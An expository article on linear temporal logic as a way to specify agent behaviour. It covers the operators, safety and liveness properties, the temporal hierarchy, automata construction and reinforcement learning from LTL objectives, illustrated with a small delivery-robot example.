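# Specifying agent behaviour in linear temporal logic: safety, reachability and over-constrained specifications

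## What does a temporal-logic formula say about behaviour?

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating how events must unfold over time. Its formulas combine simple statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the robot is in the office", with operators that mean "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". Computer scientists developed it to check software. Researchers in robotics and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, have since adopted it to state what an agent must achieve and must never do. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) covers work that checks agents driven by language models against such formulas.

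The philosopher Arthur Prior came up with the idea of a formal logic of tense in the 1950s, while thinking about free will and divine foreknowledge. Vardi (2008), in *From Church and Prior to PSL*, traces the idea into computing, where Amir Pnueli took it up in 1977. At that time, people who proved programs correct mostly thought of programs that read an input, run, and stop with an answer. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, objected that operating systems don't work this way, because for them "halting is rather an abnormal situation". The interesting questions are about what such a program does while it runs, such as whether two processes can ever enter the same protected stretch of code at once, or whether every request eventually gets a response. Pnueli's framework applies to anything that changes in discrete steps. The paper mentions robot-driving programs in passing,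 but all its examples are software.

Pnueli's logic had two temporal operators, F for "eventually" and G for "always", which cannot express some ordinary requirements. For example, if user A asks for a printer before user B does, a fair system must not give it to B until A has had it. Pnueli raised a case of this kind but did not pursue it. In 1980 Pnueli, Dov Gabbay, Saharon Shelah and Jonathan Stavi added "until" to handle such cases in *On the temporal analysis of fairness*. "Next" was also a later addition, according to Vardi (2025) in *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*.

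### An alternative to hand-written rewards

Most reinforcement learning uses a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the environment. The agent looks for behaviour that maximises the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that researchers turned to LTL because these numbers are hard to choose well.

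In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) constructed a small case in which no sensible choice works. The environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model consisting of states, actions, and the probabilities of what follows each action. The agent starts with two possible actions. The first takes it through a bad state for one step, such as bumping into a table, and then to the goal. The second takes it to the goal without entering a bad state with probability 1 − p, but otherwise leaves it in a bad state forever. The designer wants to maximise the chance of reaching the goal without entering a bad state. That chance is zero for the first action and 1 − p for the second, so the second is right for every p below 1.

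A designer could try to express this preference with rewards of +1 for the goal and −r for each step in a bad state, with a discount factor of 0.8 per step. Leaving out a common factor, the bumping action is worth 0.8 − r. The slippery action is worth 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr, because a penalty of r at every step for ever, discounted at 0.8, adds up to 5r. The slippery action therefore scores higher only if r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p. When p is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 is enough. When p is 0.3, the left-hand side is negative for every positive r, and a larger penalty puts the slippery action further behind, so no penalty expresses the designer's preference even though it is the same in both environments.

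The example depends on a reward that looks only at the current state. Littman and colleagues explain that the difficulty goes away if the state also records whether the agent has already hit something, since the designer can then apply the penalty just once. At p = 0.3, a single penalty above about 0.34 is enough. They are therefore objecting to rewards that a person writes directly over the raw states, and they still consider rewards an excellent way to control an agent. A formula provides the extra memory, which software can derive from it as an automaton.

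Mundane tasks can also require memory. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, give the example of a warehouse robot that must pick up a box at one place and then deliver it to another. The robot should be rewarded for reaching the second place only if it has already picked up the box, which cannot be determined from its position alone.

### Propositions, labels and traces

As an example, a delivery robot works on a floor with six cells: a dock, a hall, one wet-corridor cell, staff room A, staff room B, and an office. The robot starts at the dock, which connects only to the hall. From the hall, it can reach the office by two routes, through the wet cell (hall, wet, office) or through both staff rooms (hall, A, B, office). It can make each of these moves in either direction or stay where it is, and every move it attempts succeeds.

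An LTL formula about this robot refers to cells and moves only indirectly, through atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false at each step. Three are enough here: *wet*, *staff* and *office*. A labelling function connects them to the map by listing the propositions true in each state. The wet cell is labelled *wet*, both staff rooms are labelled *staff*, the office is labelled *office*, and the dock and the hall have no labels.

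As the robot moves, the labels of the cells it occupies form a trace: the sequence, step by step, of which atomic propositions are true. If the robot goes through the wet corridor and then remains in the office, its trace is

{ }, { }, {wet}, {office}, {office}, …

where the steps count from 0 and { } means that none of the propositions is true. Some information has gone. The dock and the hall look the same in the trace, as do the two staff rooms, and no formula over these three propositions can tell them apart at a single step. Terms vary between fields, incidentally. Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, model a robot's map in just this way, but they call the sequence of cells the trace and the sequence of labels a word.

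Labels are easy to write by hand for a six-cell map, but harder to produce in a real warehouse. Olivieri and colleagues consider a proposition that is true when the robot is within a certain distance of an object, the object's identifier is H123, and its weight is under 10. Evaluating it takes one piece of code to compute the distance and another to look up the object in an inventory database. They complain that most work treats this code as a black box, which makes errors more likely and the formulas harder to interpret. The complaint seems fair, because if the labelling function leaves *wet* off a wet cell, a robot can drive through the water and still produce a trace that satisfies "never wet".

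### The operators, step by step

A formula is true or false at each step of a trace. With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", and with φ and ψ standing for any formulas, the rules in Vardi's account are these:

- An atomic proposition is true at step i if it is in the set at step i.
- X φ ("next φ") is true at step i if φ is true at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true at step i if ψ is true at some step j, with j ≥ i, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j.
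- F φ ("eventually φ") abbreviates *true* U φ. It is true at step i if φ is true then or at any later step.
- G φ ("always φ") abbreviates ¬F¬φ. It is true at step i if φ is true then and at every later step.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. Some authors write G as a box, F as a diamond and X as a circle. The examples below apply the operators to the trace of the robot that took the wet corridor.

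| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositions true | none | none | wet | office | office |
| X wet | false | true | false | false | false |
| F wet | true | true | true | false | false |
| G ¬wet | false | false | false | true | true |
| wet U office | false | false | true | true | true |

F wet is still true at step 2 because "eventually" includes the present. It is false from step 3 because the operators cover only the present and future. In the last row, "until" is true immediately at step 3 because the robot is already in the office, so nothing has to hold beforehand.

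A more useful formula is ¬wet U office, "stay out of the wet until you reach the office". This trace violates it because the robot is wet at step 2 and reaches the office only at step 3. A robot that never leaves the dock also violates it, since "until" requires its right-hand side to become true at some point. The formula is weaker than G ¬wet ∧ F office. A robot that reaches the office through the staff rooms and goes home through the wet corridor satisfies the "until" formula but violates the conjunction. The task in the example with the table has the same form, ¬bad U goal.

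Because G φ ("always φ") abbreviates ¬F ¬φ, denying it is the same as asserting F ¬φ ("eventually not φ"). In a note on *‘Sometime’ is Sometimes ‘Not Never’*, Leslie Lamport gives the example that if it does not always rain, then eventually it stops raining. He recalls that participants in a Stanford seminar on Pnueli's logic, around 1978, found this very confusing because the words had their everyday meanings.

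Yang and colleagues use three standard control exercises as illustrations, and each needs only a few symbols. In Cart-Pole the agent must keep a pole upright on a moving cart, which is G up. In Mountain-Car it must get a car to its goal at the top of a hill, which is F goal. In Pendulum-Swing-Up it must swing a hanging pendulum to the top and hold it there, which is F G up, meaning that from some step on, *up* stays true for ever. The trace { }, {up}, { }, {up}, {up}, {up}, … satisfies F G up because *up* holds from step 3 on, even though the pendulum falls at step 2. A pendulum that whirls round for ever, { }, {up}, { }, {up}, …, does not satisfy F G up, but it does satisfy G F up, "always, eventually up", which requires only that the pendulum keep returning to the top.

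Short formulas can leave out things a designer cares about. F goal sets no deadline, so a car that arrives after a million steps satisfies it as well as one that arrives after ten. Plain LTL can express time limits, but only clumsily, because it can count only by nesting X operators. As Yang and colleagues point out, "a holds for 100 steps" becomes a conjunction of 100 terms.

### Traces that end

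Standard LTL describes infinite traces, which suits an operating system better than a robot that delivers a parcel and stops. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, examine LTLf, the variant for finite traces. It has the same symbols and almost the same rules, but every step the operators refer to must lie within the trace. In LTLf, F office means that the robot reaches the office before the trace ends. According to Olivieri and colleagues, most current work that derives rewards from logic uses this variant.

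Some formulas change meaning on finite traces. The last step has no next step, so X φ is false there whatever φ is, and X wet and X ¬wet are both false. F G up and G F up both mean that *up* is true at the last step. For example, F G up is true on the finite trace { }, {up}, { }, {up}, because the pendulum is up at the last step, although it may only have been passing through the top when the recording stopped. Someone who checks F G up on recorded episodes is therefore checking only whether the pendulum is up at the end, not whether it would stay up. Conditional requirements such as G(request → F grant), "whenever a request arrives, a grant follows", are as meaningful on finite traces as on infinite ones.

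### From one trace to a policy

A formula is true or false of a single trace. An agent chooses its actions by a rule called a policy, and when chance plays a part, one policy can produce many traces. Each policy therefore has a probability of producing a trace that satisfies the formula. Yang and colleagues call this the satisfaction probability, and an agent with an LTL objective should make it as high as possible.

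Suppose the delivery robot tosses a fair coin in the hall, takes the wet corridor on heads and the staff rooms on tails, and then stays in the office. This policy satisfies G ¬wet with probability 1/2 and F office with probability 1. A policy can satisfy a formula with probability 1 even if some possible trace violates it. For example, if the robot instead tossed the coin at every step in the hall and left only on heads, it would still reach the office with probability 1, although an endless run of tails would keep it in the hall for ever.

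The best policy for a formula may also depend on what has already happened. A robot told to fetch a form from the office and bring it back to the dock must turn one way in the hall on the way out and the other way on the return, so it can't choose its direction from its current cell alone.

### Three rules for the delivery robot

The robot's specification, the set of formulas that its traces must satisfy, has three parts:

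- G ¬wet: never enter the wet corridor.
- G ¬staff: never enter a staff room.
- F office: eventually reach the office.

Joining them with "and" gives the single formula G ¬wet ∧ G ¬staff ∧ F office, which is true of a trace only if all three parts are. Three traces are easy to check by hand.

If the robot stays at the dock for ever, its trace is { }, { }, { }, …. Neither *wet* nor *staff* is ever true, so the trace satisfies both prohibitions. *Office* is never true either, so F office is false.

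If the robot goes from the dock to the hall, through the wet cell to the office, and stays there, its trace is { }, { }, {wet}, {office}, {office}, …, as in the table above. G ¬wet is false because the robot is in the wet cell at step 2. G ¬staff is true because the robot never enters a staff room, and F office is true because it reaches the office at step 3.

If it goes through the staff rooms instead, the trace is { }, { }, {staff}, {staff}, {office}, {office}, …. It never gets wet and it reaches the office at step 4, but it violates G ¬staff by entering a staff room at step 2.

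| Route | G ¬wet | G ¬staff | F office | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the dock | true | true | false | false |
| Through the wet cell | false | true | true | false |
| Through the staff rooms | true | false | true | false |

The robot spends two steps where it should not be on the staff route and one on the wet route, but this difference does not affect the formulas' truth values. G ¬staff is false whether the robot takes one forbidden step or many, and the combined formula is equally false for a robot that delivers its parcel with wet wheels and one that never sets out.

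## What is the difference between a safety and a reachability requirement?

A robot that reaches the office with wet wheels and a robot that never leaves the dock both violate the delivery specification, but an observer can confirm only the first violation after a finite number of steps. The first robot fails at step 2, when it enters the wet cell, and nothing it does afterwards can undo that. The second could always set out at the next step, so its failure never becomes certain.

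"Never enter the wet corridor" is a safety property, which means that any violation becomes evident after finitely many steps. "Eventually reach the office" is a reachability property, which requires some condition to hold at least once. Success becomes evident after finitely many steps, but failure may never become evident.

### Bad prefixes and good prefixes

*Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) defines safety formally in terms of bad prefixes. A prefix is a finite beginning of a trace, and it is bad for a formula if every infinite continuation of it violates the formula. A formula is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. For G ¬wet, the sequence { }, { }, {wet} is a bad prefix, and it is minimal because no shorter prefix of it is bad.

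A good prefix for a formula is one whose every infinite continuation satisfies the formula. A formula is a co-safety property if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix. For F office, any prefix that contains an *office* step is good. The negation of a safety property is a co-safety property, and vice versa, because a bad prefix for a formula is a good prefix for its negation. For example, the negation of G ¬wet is F wet. Reachability properties are the simplest co-safety properties. Another is ¬wet U office, which a robot satisfies once it reaches the office without getting wet on the way, whatever happens afterwards.

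A safety property need not involve danger; "never enter the office" is one example. It need not forbid any particular state either. Kupferman and Vardi give the example of a requirement that allows only two traces, 0 forever and 1 forever. Any other trace must switch digits at some point, and the prefix up to and including the switch is bad.

These definitions cover every continuation, including those the floor plan rules out. At its dock, the delivery robot is already unable to obey all three of its rules, because both routes to the office are forbidden. But { } is not a bad prefix for the combined formula, because the sequence { }, {office}, {office}, … satisfies it, even though no robot on this floor could produce that sequence.

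### Liveness, and how every property splits in two

Leslie Lamport introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness" for programs in 1977. Informally, a safety property states that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property states that some good thing eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines a liveness property as one that every finite prefix can be extended to satisfy. A liveness property therefore has no bad prefixes.

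F office is a liveness property by this definition. So is G F office, "keep returning to the office", where the good thing is an endless series of visits rather than an event at a single moment. But ¬wet U office is not a liveness property, because if the agent gets wet before it arrives, nothing it does later can satisfy the formula. Liveness and co-safety therefore overlap but are not the same.

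Alpern and Schneider considered narrower definitions of liveness. Under one of them, adding any finite prefix to a trace that satisfies the property must produce a trace that also satisfies it. F office meets this condition, but "every request eventually gets a response" does not, because a trace with no requests or responses satisfies it until a single request is added to the front. They thought guaranteed service obviously ought to count as liveness, so they kept the broader definition.

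Their main theorem is that every property P, meaning any set of infinite traces, is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. They prove it with topology, but the construction is short enough to check directly.

- Let S be the set of traces whose every prefix has some continuation in P. S contains P. It is a safety property, because a trace outside S has a prefix with no continuation in P, and every other trace with that prefix is outside S as well.
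- Let L contain the traces in P together with all traces outside S. L is a liveness property. If a prefix has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside S and so in L.
- A trace that is in both S and L must be in P, and every trace in P is in both.

The safety part S of ¬wet U office is "never wet before reaching the office". A robot that stays dry and never arrives also satisfies S. F office can serve as the liveness part. The delivery specification is already split this way, since its two prohibitions are the safety part and F office is the liveness part.

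The split is not unique, and Alpern and Schneider also prove that any property is the conjunction of two liveness properties, provided there are at least two states. This is possible because liveness properties can contradict one another. For example, F G office and F G ¬office can each still be satisfied after any prefix, but no trace satisfies both. Gordon Plotkin, whose topological idea they had used, was unhappy with their definition for this reason. A specification can therefore list goals that cannot all be met together, even though each one can still be met after any prefix.

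Manna and Pnueli (1990) explain in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* that the two kinds of property also need different proofs. To prove a safety property, one shows that a condition holds at the start and that every action preserves it. To prove a liveness property, one finds a measure of the distance from the good thing and shows that it keeps shrinking. Suppose the robot always takes the staff-room route. It never gets wet, because it starts in a dry cell and each move leads to another dry cell. It reaches the office because the number of moves remaining falls from 4 to 0.

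### What a finite observation can settle

Manna and Pnueli classify properties more finely, by how many of a trace's prefixes must belong to a chosen set of acceptable finite traces. A safety property requires every prefix to be acceptable, and a guarantee property, their name for co-safety, requires at least one. A recurrence property requires infinitely many, and a persistence property requires all but finitely many. Boolean combinations of safety and guarantee properties are called obligation properties. Boolean combinations of recurrence and persistence properties are called reactivity properties, and these include everything LTL can express.

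Yang and colleagues add a class of formulas that are both safety and guarantee properties, which they call finitary. (Manna and Pnueli use "finitary" for sets of finite traces.) A formula is finitary if there is a horizon H such that the first H steps of any trace determine whether the trace satisfies the formula. Finitary formulas are the only ones for which a learning agent can have a general performance guarantee in an unknown environment.

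| Class | Example | Can a finite trace confirm it? | Can a finite trace refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitary | reach the office by step 4 | yes | yes |
| Safety | G ¬wet | no | yes |
| Guarantee | F office | yes | no |
| Obligation | G ¬wet ∧ F office | no | only by a wet step |
| Recurrence | G F office | no | no |
| Persistence | F G office | no | no |
| Reactivity | G F office ∧ F G ¬wet | no | no |

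The answers apply to the examples, and other properties in the same class can differ. For instance, ¬wet U office and F office are both guarantee properties, but a wet step before the agent reaches the office refutes only the first. The classes are nested, so every safety or guarantee property is also an obligation property, every obligation property is both a recurrence and a persistence property, and all of these are reactivity properties.

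A million steps without reaching the office do not refute F office, since the next label could be {office}. An observer would need to see the entire trace to establish a violation from the trace alone. Other knowledge, such as a map showing no route to the office, can settle the question sooner.

With a deadline, a reachability requirement can be violated after finitely many steps. "Reach the office by step 4" is the formula office ∨ X office ∨ XX office ∨ XXX office ∨ XXXX office, where ∨ means "or". If the robot has not reached the office by step 4, the violation is final. Someone who knows the map can tell even earlier that the robot will miss the deadline. The quickest route from the dock to the office takes three moves, so a robot still at the dock at step 2 cannot arrive before step 5.

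Robotics papers often include such a deadline. *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (Sun and Shoukry, 2022) defines a reach-avoid task in which a robot must reach a goal within H steps and avoid every obstacle during those steps. The paper labels the reaching part "liveness", but it isn't liveness by Alpern and Schneider's definition, because the deadline gives it bad prefixes.

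Most patterns in at least one standard catalogue are safety properties. Spot's *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, a guide to software that classifies formulas, sorts 55 patterns that Dwyer and colleagues published in 1998. It lists 37 as safety properties, 12 as recurrence properties and only one as a guarantee property. These counts don't measure how often engineers use each pattern.

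### Telling the class from the formula

Deciding whether an arbitrary LTL formula is a safety property is PSPACE-complete, according to Kupferman and Vardi, so every known method can take time exponential in the formula's length. A faster test, which Kupferman and Vardi credit to A. Prasad Sistla, identifies many safety properties. Every negation is moved inwards until it is directly in front of an atomic proposition, so that ¬F wet becomes G ¬wet. If the only temporal operators are then G and X, the formula is a safety property.

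The corresponding test for co-safety allows the operators X, F and U. Formulas that pass it form syntactically co-safe LTL, which Sun and Shoukry use for robot missions because a finite run is enough to complete a mission.

A formula can fail these tests and still belong to the class. For example, ¬wet U G ¬wet contains a U, but it means the same as G ¬wet. Other safety properties need more than G and X. "Never wet before reaching the office" needs a "weak until", which works like "until" but does not require its right-hand side ever to become true. Spot uses a wider safe syntax that includes this operator. Every safety property that LTL can express has an equivalent formula in that syntax, but Spot cannot always find it.

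### An automaton for the delivery robot

Finite prefixes decide safety and co-safety properties, so a simple machine can recognise them. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger et al., 2025) uses deterministic finite automata to describe robot tasks. Such an automaton has finitely many states, including one initial state and some accepting states, and a table that gives the next state for each current state and label. It reads a trace one label at a time and accepts if it ends in an accepting state. One can build an automaton that accepts exactly the bad prefixes of a safety formula, or exactly the good prefixes of a co-safety formula. Every formula of LTLf, the finite-trace variant of LTL, also has an equivalent automaton of this type.

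Kupferman and Vardi prove that the automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Their proof uses a formula about whether the n bits after a marker repeat an n-bit word from before it. The formula's length grows only with the square of n, but the automaton needs a separate state for every set of words that may have come before the marker. There are 2^n words and so 2^(2^n) sets, which is more than four billion when n is 5.

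Their remedy is to allow an automaton that misses some bad prefixes, as long as it detects at least one in every violating trace. For G ¬wet, such an automaton could report the violation one step late. For the safety formulas that people naturally write, it is no harder to build than the standard automaton for LTL, which is at worst singly exponential.

The delivery robot needs only three states. The automaton starts in "not yet", and only "done" is accepting.

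| Current state | Label has *wet* or *staff* | Label has *office* only | Label is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet: office not reached, no rule broken | broken | done | not yet |
| Done: office reached, no rule broken | broken | done | done |
| Broken: a prohibition violated | broken | broken | broken |

On the wet route, the automaton reads two empty labels and stays in "not yet", then moves to "broken" at step 2 and remains there when the robot reaches the office. The staff-room route also leads to "broken". If the robot waits at the dock, the automaton stays in "not yet" forever. No route on this floor leads to "done". If the wet cell dried out and lost its label, the trace { }, { }, { }, {office} would reach "done" at step 3.

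A finite trace satisfies the specification if the automaton ends in "done". For an infinite trace, the automaton must reach "done" and never leave it, since the robot can still break a rule on the way home after delivering its parcel. To enforce the prohibitions while the robot acts, an engineer can treat the table as a game in which the robot must never enter "broken".

### Two ways to write a reach-avoid task

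A reach-avoid task without a deadline has the form G ¬bad ∧ F goal, where *bad* stands for "wet or staff". Some authors write ¬bad U goal instead, which needs a different table. From "done", every label leads back to "done", and from "not yet", any label with *office* leads to "done", even if it also contains *wet* or *staff*. With the "until" formula, the robot can prove success as soon as it arrives, but with the conjunction it never can, because a later *bad* label would still violate the formula.

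The "until" formula is the weaker of the two because it restricts only the steps before the robot reaches the office. It allows the forbidden label both on the journey home and at the moment of arrival. If the office itself floods, a robot that stays dry until it reaches a step labelled {office, wet} satisfies ¬wet U office but violates G ¬wet.

Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026) state when the two formulas are interchangeable in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*. In their grid world, the goal is not a bomb, and reaching it ends both the episode and the trace. A delivery robot meets these conditions if its task ends at a dry office or if it stays there for ever, but not if it has to come back.

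### Safe and useless

A specification that contains only prohibitions often has a trivial solution. Manna and Pnueli give the example of two processes that must never be in a protected stretch of code at the same time. If the specification doesn't also require that each process eventually gets in, a program that never lets either one in satisfies it.

Ansarifard and colleagues found the same defect in a learned policy. They trained neural networks on recorded episodes, using an objective that combined imitation of the recordings with a term for satisfying a formula. One network was a Decision Transformer, which chooses actions by predicting the next part of a sequence. With the formula G ¬bomb and a weight of 0.6 on that term, it satisfied the formula by never hitting a bomb, but it never reached a goal. At a weight of 0.8, it avoided every bomb and reached the goal in every episode, so the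 safety formula permitted the useless behaviour but did not make it inevitable.

Adding the goal made the task much harder for a second network, the Trajectory Transformer. When it was trained without any formula, 35% of its episodes satisfied G ¬bomb, but fewer than 2% satisfied G ¬bomb ∧ F goal. The best weights raised these figures to about 50% and 5%.

Conflicts usually appear when a reachability requirement is added to a set of prohibitions. The delivery robot can obey both prohibitions, and many more like them, by staying at the dock. It has to move towards a forbidden cell only when F office is added. This holds as long as the agent has somewhere it is allowed to wait, which an aircraft in flight does not. Some safety properties also require action. For example, G(alarm → X dock), "be at the dock one step after any alarm", uses only G and X, but a robot that stays in the office violates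 it one step after the first alarm.

### What single traces leave out

Both definitions treat a property as a set of traces, and an agent satisfies the property if all its traces are in the set. A requirement such as "Reach the office in at least 95% of runs" does not fit this form, because it concerns how often a policy produces each trace, and no individual trace satisfies or violates it. The satisfaction probability that Yang and colleagues use is part of the agent's objective and does not change the formula.

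Linear temporal logic can only partly express degrees of harm. A formula can set a threshold. For example, G(wet → X G ¬wet) allows one wet step and forbids a second. But all violations beyond the threshold count the same.

Requirements that compare traces, which computer scientists call hyperproperties, cannot be expressed as a set of permitted traces. Suppose the robot must take the same route on every run, so that nobody can guess from its path what it is carrying. It could obey this rule by always taking the wet corridor or by always going through the staff rooms. The set of permitted traces would therefore have to include both routes, but it would then also permit a robot that switches between them.

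## How does an agent learn to satisfy a formula?

A reinforcement-learning agent needs a reward after every step, but a formula is only true or false of a whole trace. Most methods therefore translate the formula into an automaton, combine it with the environment, attach rewards to the automaton's accepting states, and run an ordinary learning algorithm on the result.

### The product of floor and automaton

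The delivery robot's automaton has three states ("not yet", "done" and "broken") and its floor has six cells. Combining the two gives a new environment, called the product, whose 18 states are pairs such as (hall, not yet). Each time the robot enters a cell, the automaton reads that cell's label and updates its state. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) defines the probability of going from (s, q) to (s′, q′) under a given action as the environment's own probability of going from s to s′ if the label of s′ takes the automaton from q to q′, and zero otherwise.

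| Cell | Not yet | Done | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | start | no route | can occur |
| Hall | can occur | no route | can occur |
| Wet cell | contradicts label | contradicts label | can occur |
| Staff room A | contradicts label | contradicts label | can occur |
| Staff room B | contradicts label | contradicts label | can occur |
| Office | contradicts label | no route | can occur |

Eight of the 18 pairs can occur. Seven contradict the labels and could not occur on any floor plan. For instance, a robot in the wet cell has just broken a rule, so its automaton cannot be in "not yet". The other three would count as success, but no route on this floor leads to them. If the designer gives rewards only in "done" pairs, the robot gets none whatever it does, and it cannot tell from its rewards whether the task is impossible or just hard.

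Suppose the designer drops the rule about staff rooms. The automaton then treats a *staff* label like an empty one, and 15 of the 18 pairs can occur, including (office, done). The robot can now learn the task with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the discounted reward that will follow each action in each state. After each move, it shifts the estimate for that move towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action.

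Let the reward be 1 for every step that ends in a "done" pair, and the discount factor 0.9. Staying in the office forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The move from staff room B into the office is also worth 10, the move from A to B is worth 9, and the move from the hall to A is worth 8.1. The move from the hall into the wet cell is worth 0, because every pair after it is "broken". Once the estimates have settled near these values, the robot turns from the hall towards the staff rooms.

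Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) point out in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* that software can run the automaton alongside the real environment and pair their current states. The robot therefore doesn't need a map, and no one has to build the product in advance. The automaton state also provides the memory needed for a task such as fetching a form and bringing it back, because the product treats the hall on the way out and the hall on the way back as different states.

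### Why the first rewards for infinite traces failed

An infinite trace has no last step at which to check the automaton's state, so automata for full LTL accept or reject a trace based on which states the run visits infinitely often. A Büchi automaton accepts a trace if its run visits accepting states infinitely often. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs, each with a good set and a bad set of states. It accepts if, for at least one pair, the run visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often. Every LTL formula has an equivalent deterministic Rabin automaton, but some, such as F G office, have no equivalent deterministic Büchi automaton.

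Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, were the first to derive rewards for this kind of learning from a Rabin automaton. For each of the automaton's pairs, they defined a reward function on the product that was positive in the good set, negative in the bad set and zero elsewhere. The agent learned one policy per pair, and a check afterwards showed which policies satisfied the formula. They also stated a theorem for the case where some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. In that case, maximising the reward for at least one pair yields such a policy, provided the penalty for the bad set is large enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1.

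The theorem is false. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives two counterexamples. One has four cells in a square. The agent starts in one corner, the two neighbouring cells are labelled g0 and g1, and the opposite corner is labelled b. The agent must eventually stay in g0 forever or stay in g1 forever, and must never enter b. It can rest or "go", which moves it to one of the two neighbouring cells at random.

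If both neighbours are equally likely, the agent should go once and then rest wherever it lands, which satisfies the formula with certainty. But each reward function gives reward for settling in only one of the two cells. So if an agent trained to settle in g0 lands in g1, it will go again, and half the time that move takes it to b. Overall, it reaches g0 with probability 2/3 and b with probability 1/3. Training on the other pair produces the same failure with g0 and g1 swapped.

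The other counterexample has a single pair with an empty bad set, so the failure cannot come from choosing the wrong pair. It arises because the reward depends on how often accepting transitions occur, whereas the formula only requires that they never stop occurring. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to produce an accepting transition every ten steps with one that, with probability 0.5, produces one at every step and otherwise never produces any. The first policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 and earns 0.1 per step. The second satisfies it with probability 0.5 but earns 0.5 per step on average, so an agent that maximises average reward chooses the second.

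### Limit-deterministic automata

Hahn and colleagues fixed the method by replacing the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. This automaton has an initial part without accepting transitions and a deterministic final part, and a run moves from the first to the second by a single guess. For F G office, the automaton stays in the initial part until it guesses that the robot will be in the office from then on. In the final part, it takes accepting transitions as long as the label is {office}, and any other label sends it to a dead end.

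In the product, the jump becomes an extra action, so the agent decides when to commit. A robot that has just reached the office and means to stay can safely jump. For the limit-deterministic automata that Hahn and colleagues use, some policy on the product always achieves the highest possible probability of satisfying the formula. This is not guaranteed for arbitrary nondeterministic automata, because the right choice may depend on chance events that have not happened yet.

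They also changed the reward. Whenever the agent takes an accepting transition, it moves with a small probability 1 − ζ to an extra state that gives a reward, and otherwise continues as before. After k accepting transitions, it has reached the extra state with probability 1 − ζ^k. If ζ is 0.99, this probability is about 10% after ten accepting transitions and approaches 100% if they continue forever, however widely spaced they are. In the comparison above, the reliable policy now scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.5, so the reliable policy correctly ranks higher.

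Hahn and colleagues prove that, in any given environment, maximising this reward also maximises the satisfaction probability once ζ exceeds some threshold below 1. The threshold depends on how much better the best policy is than the next best and on how many accepting transitions a run can collect before it settles into its final pattern, neither of which an agent in an unknown environment knows.

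One of their tests shows what happens when ζ is too low. The agent chooses between two chains of states. The first is full of accepting transitions but ends in a loop that has none, while the second has none until it reaches an accepting loop. For low values of ζ, Q-learning estimated equal values for the two chains after 20,000 episodes, and a policy that mixed them satisfied the formula half the time. At higher values of ζ, the satisfaction probability jumped to 1, but the estimate for the first chain fell to its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

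At that setting the agent has to make 10,000 accepting transitions, on average, before it receives any reward. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, acknowledge that the rewards arrive very late and that learning therefore needs long episodes. They propose giving rewards earlier, in a way that amounts to an unusual form of discounting. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, also let the discount depend on progress through the formula. Hasanbeig and colleagues based their rewards on limit-deterministic automata too, and these automata have remained the usual choice. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) adopts them because a Rabin condition is "difficult, if not impossible"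 to turn into a reward.

The difficulty concerns model-free learners, which work from rewards alone. A model-based learner estimates the environment's transition probabilities and computes a policy from them, so it can use a Rabin automaton without inventing a reward. It can also learn faster by using the product's structure. Sadigh and colleagues noticed that an action's effect on the robot's position does not depend on the automaton state. One real step from the hall to staff room A therefore provides information about all three of the hall's pairs.

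### Reward machines, restraining bolts and average reward

A designer can also skip the formula and write the automaton directly, as a reward machine. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) defines a reward machine as a finite-state machine that reads labels and has a separate reward function for each internal state. Olivieri and colleagues note that an automaton derived from an LTLf formula is a simple reward machine with rewards of 0 and 1. Writing the machine by hand avoids the work of translating a long formula, which Brindise and colleagues regard as one reason practical examples tend to stay simple. However, the designer then has no short formula for another person to check.

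Restraining bolts, which De Giacomo and colleagues named after the devices that limit what droids can do in Star Wars, separate the agent from the rules it has to follow. The agent has its own sensors and rewards. The bolt has different sensors and a set of LTLf formulas, and it sends the agent only the current automaton states and some extra reward. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. The bolt requires it to serve everyone exactly one of each and to give no alcohol to minors, although the robot can't recognise individual guests or remember whom it has served. In another, two agents with different abilities learned to play the video game Breakout under the same bolt, which required them to clear the columns of bricks from left to right.

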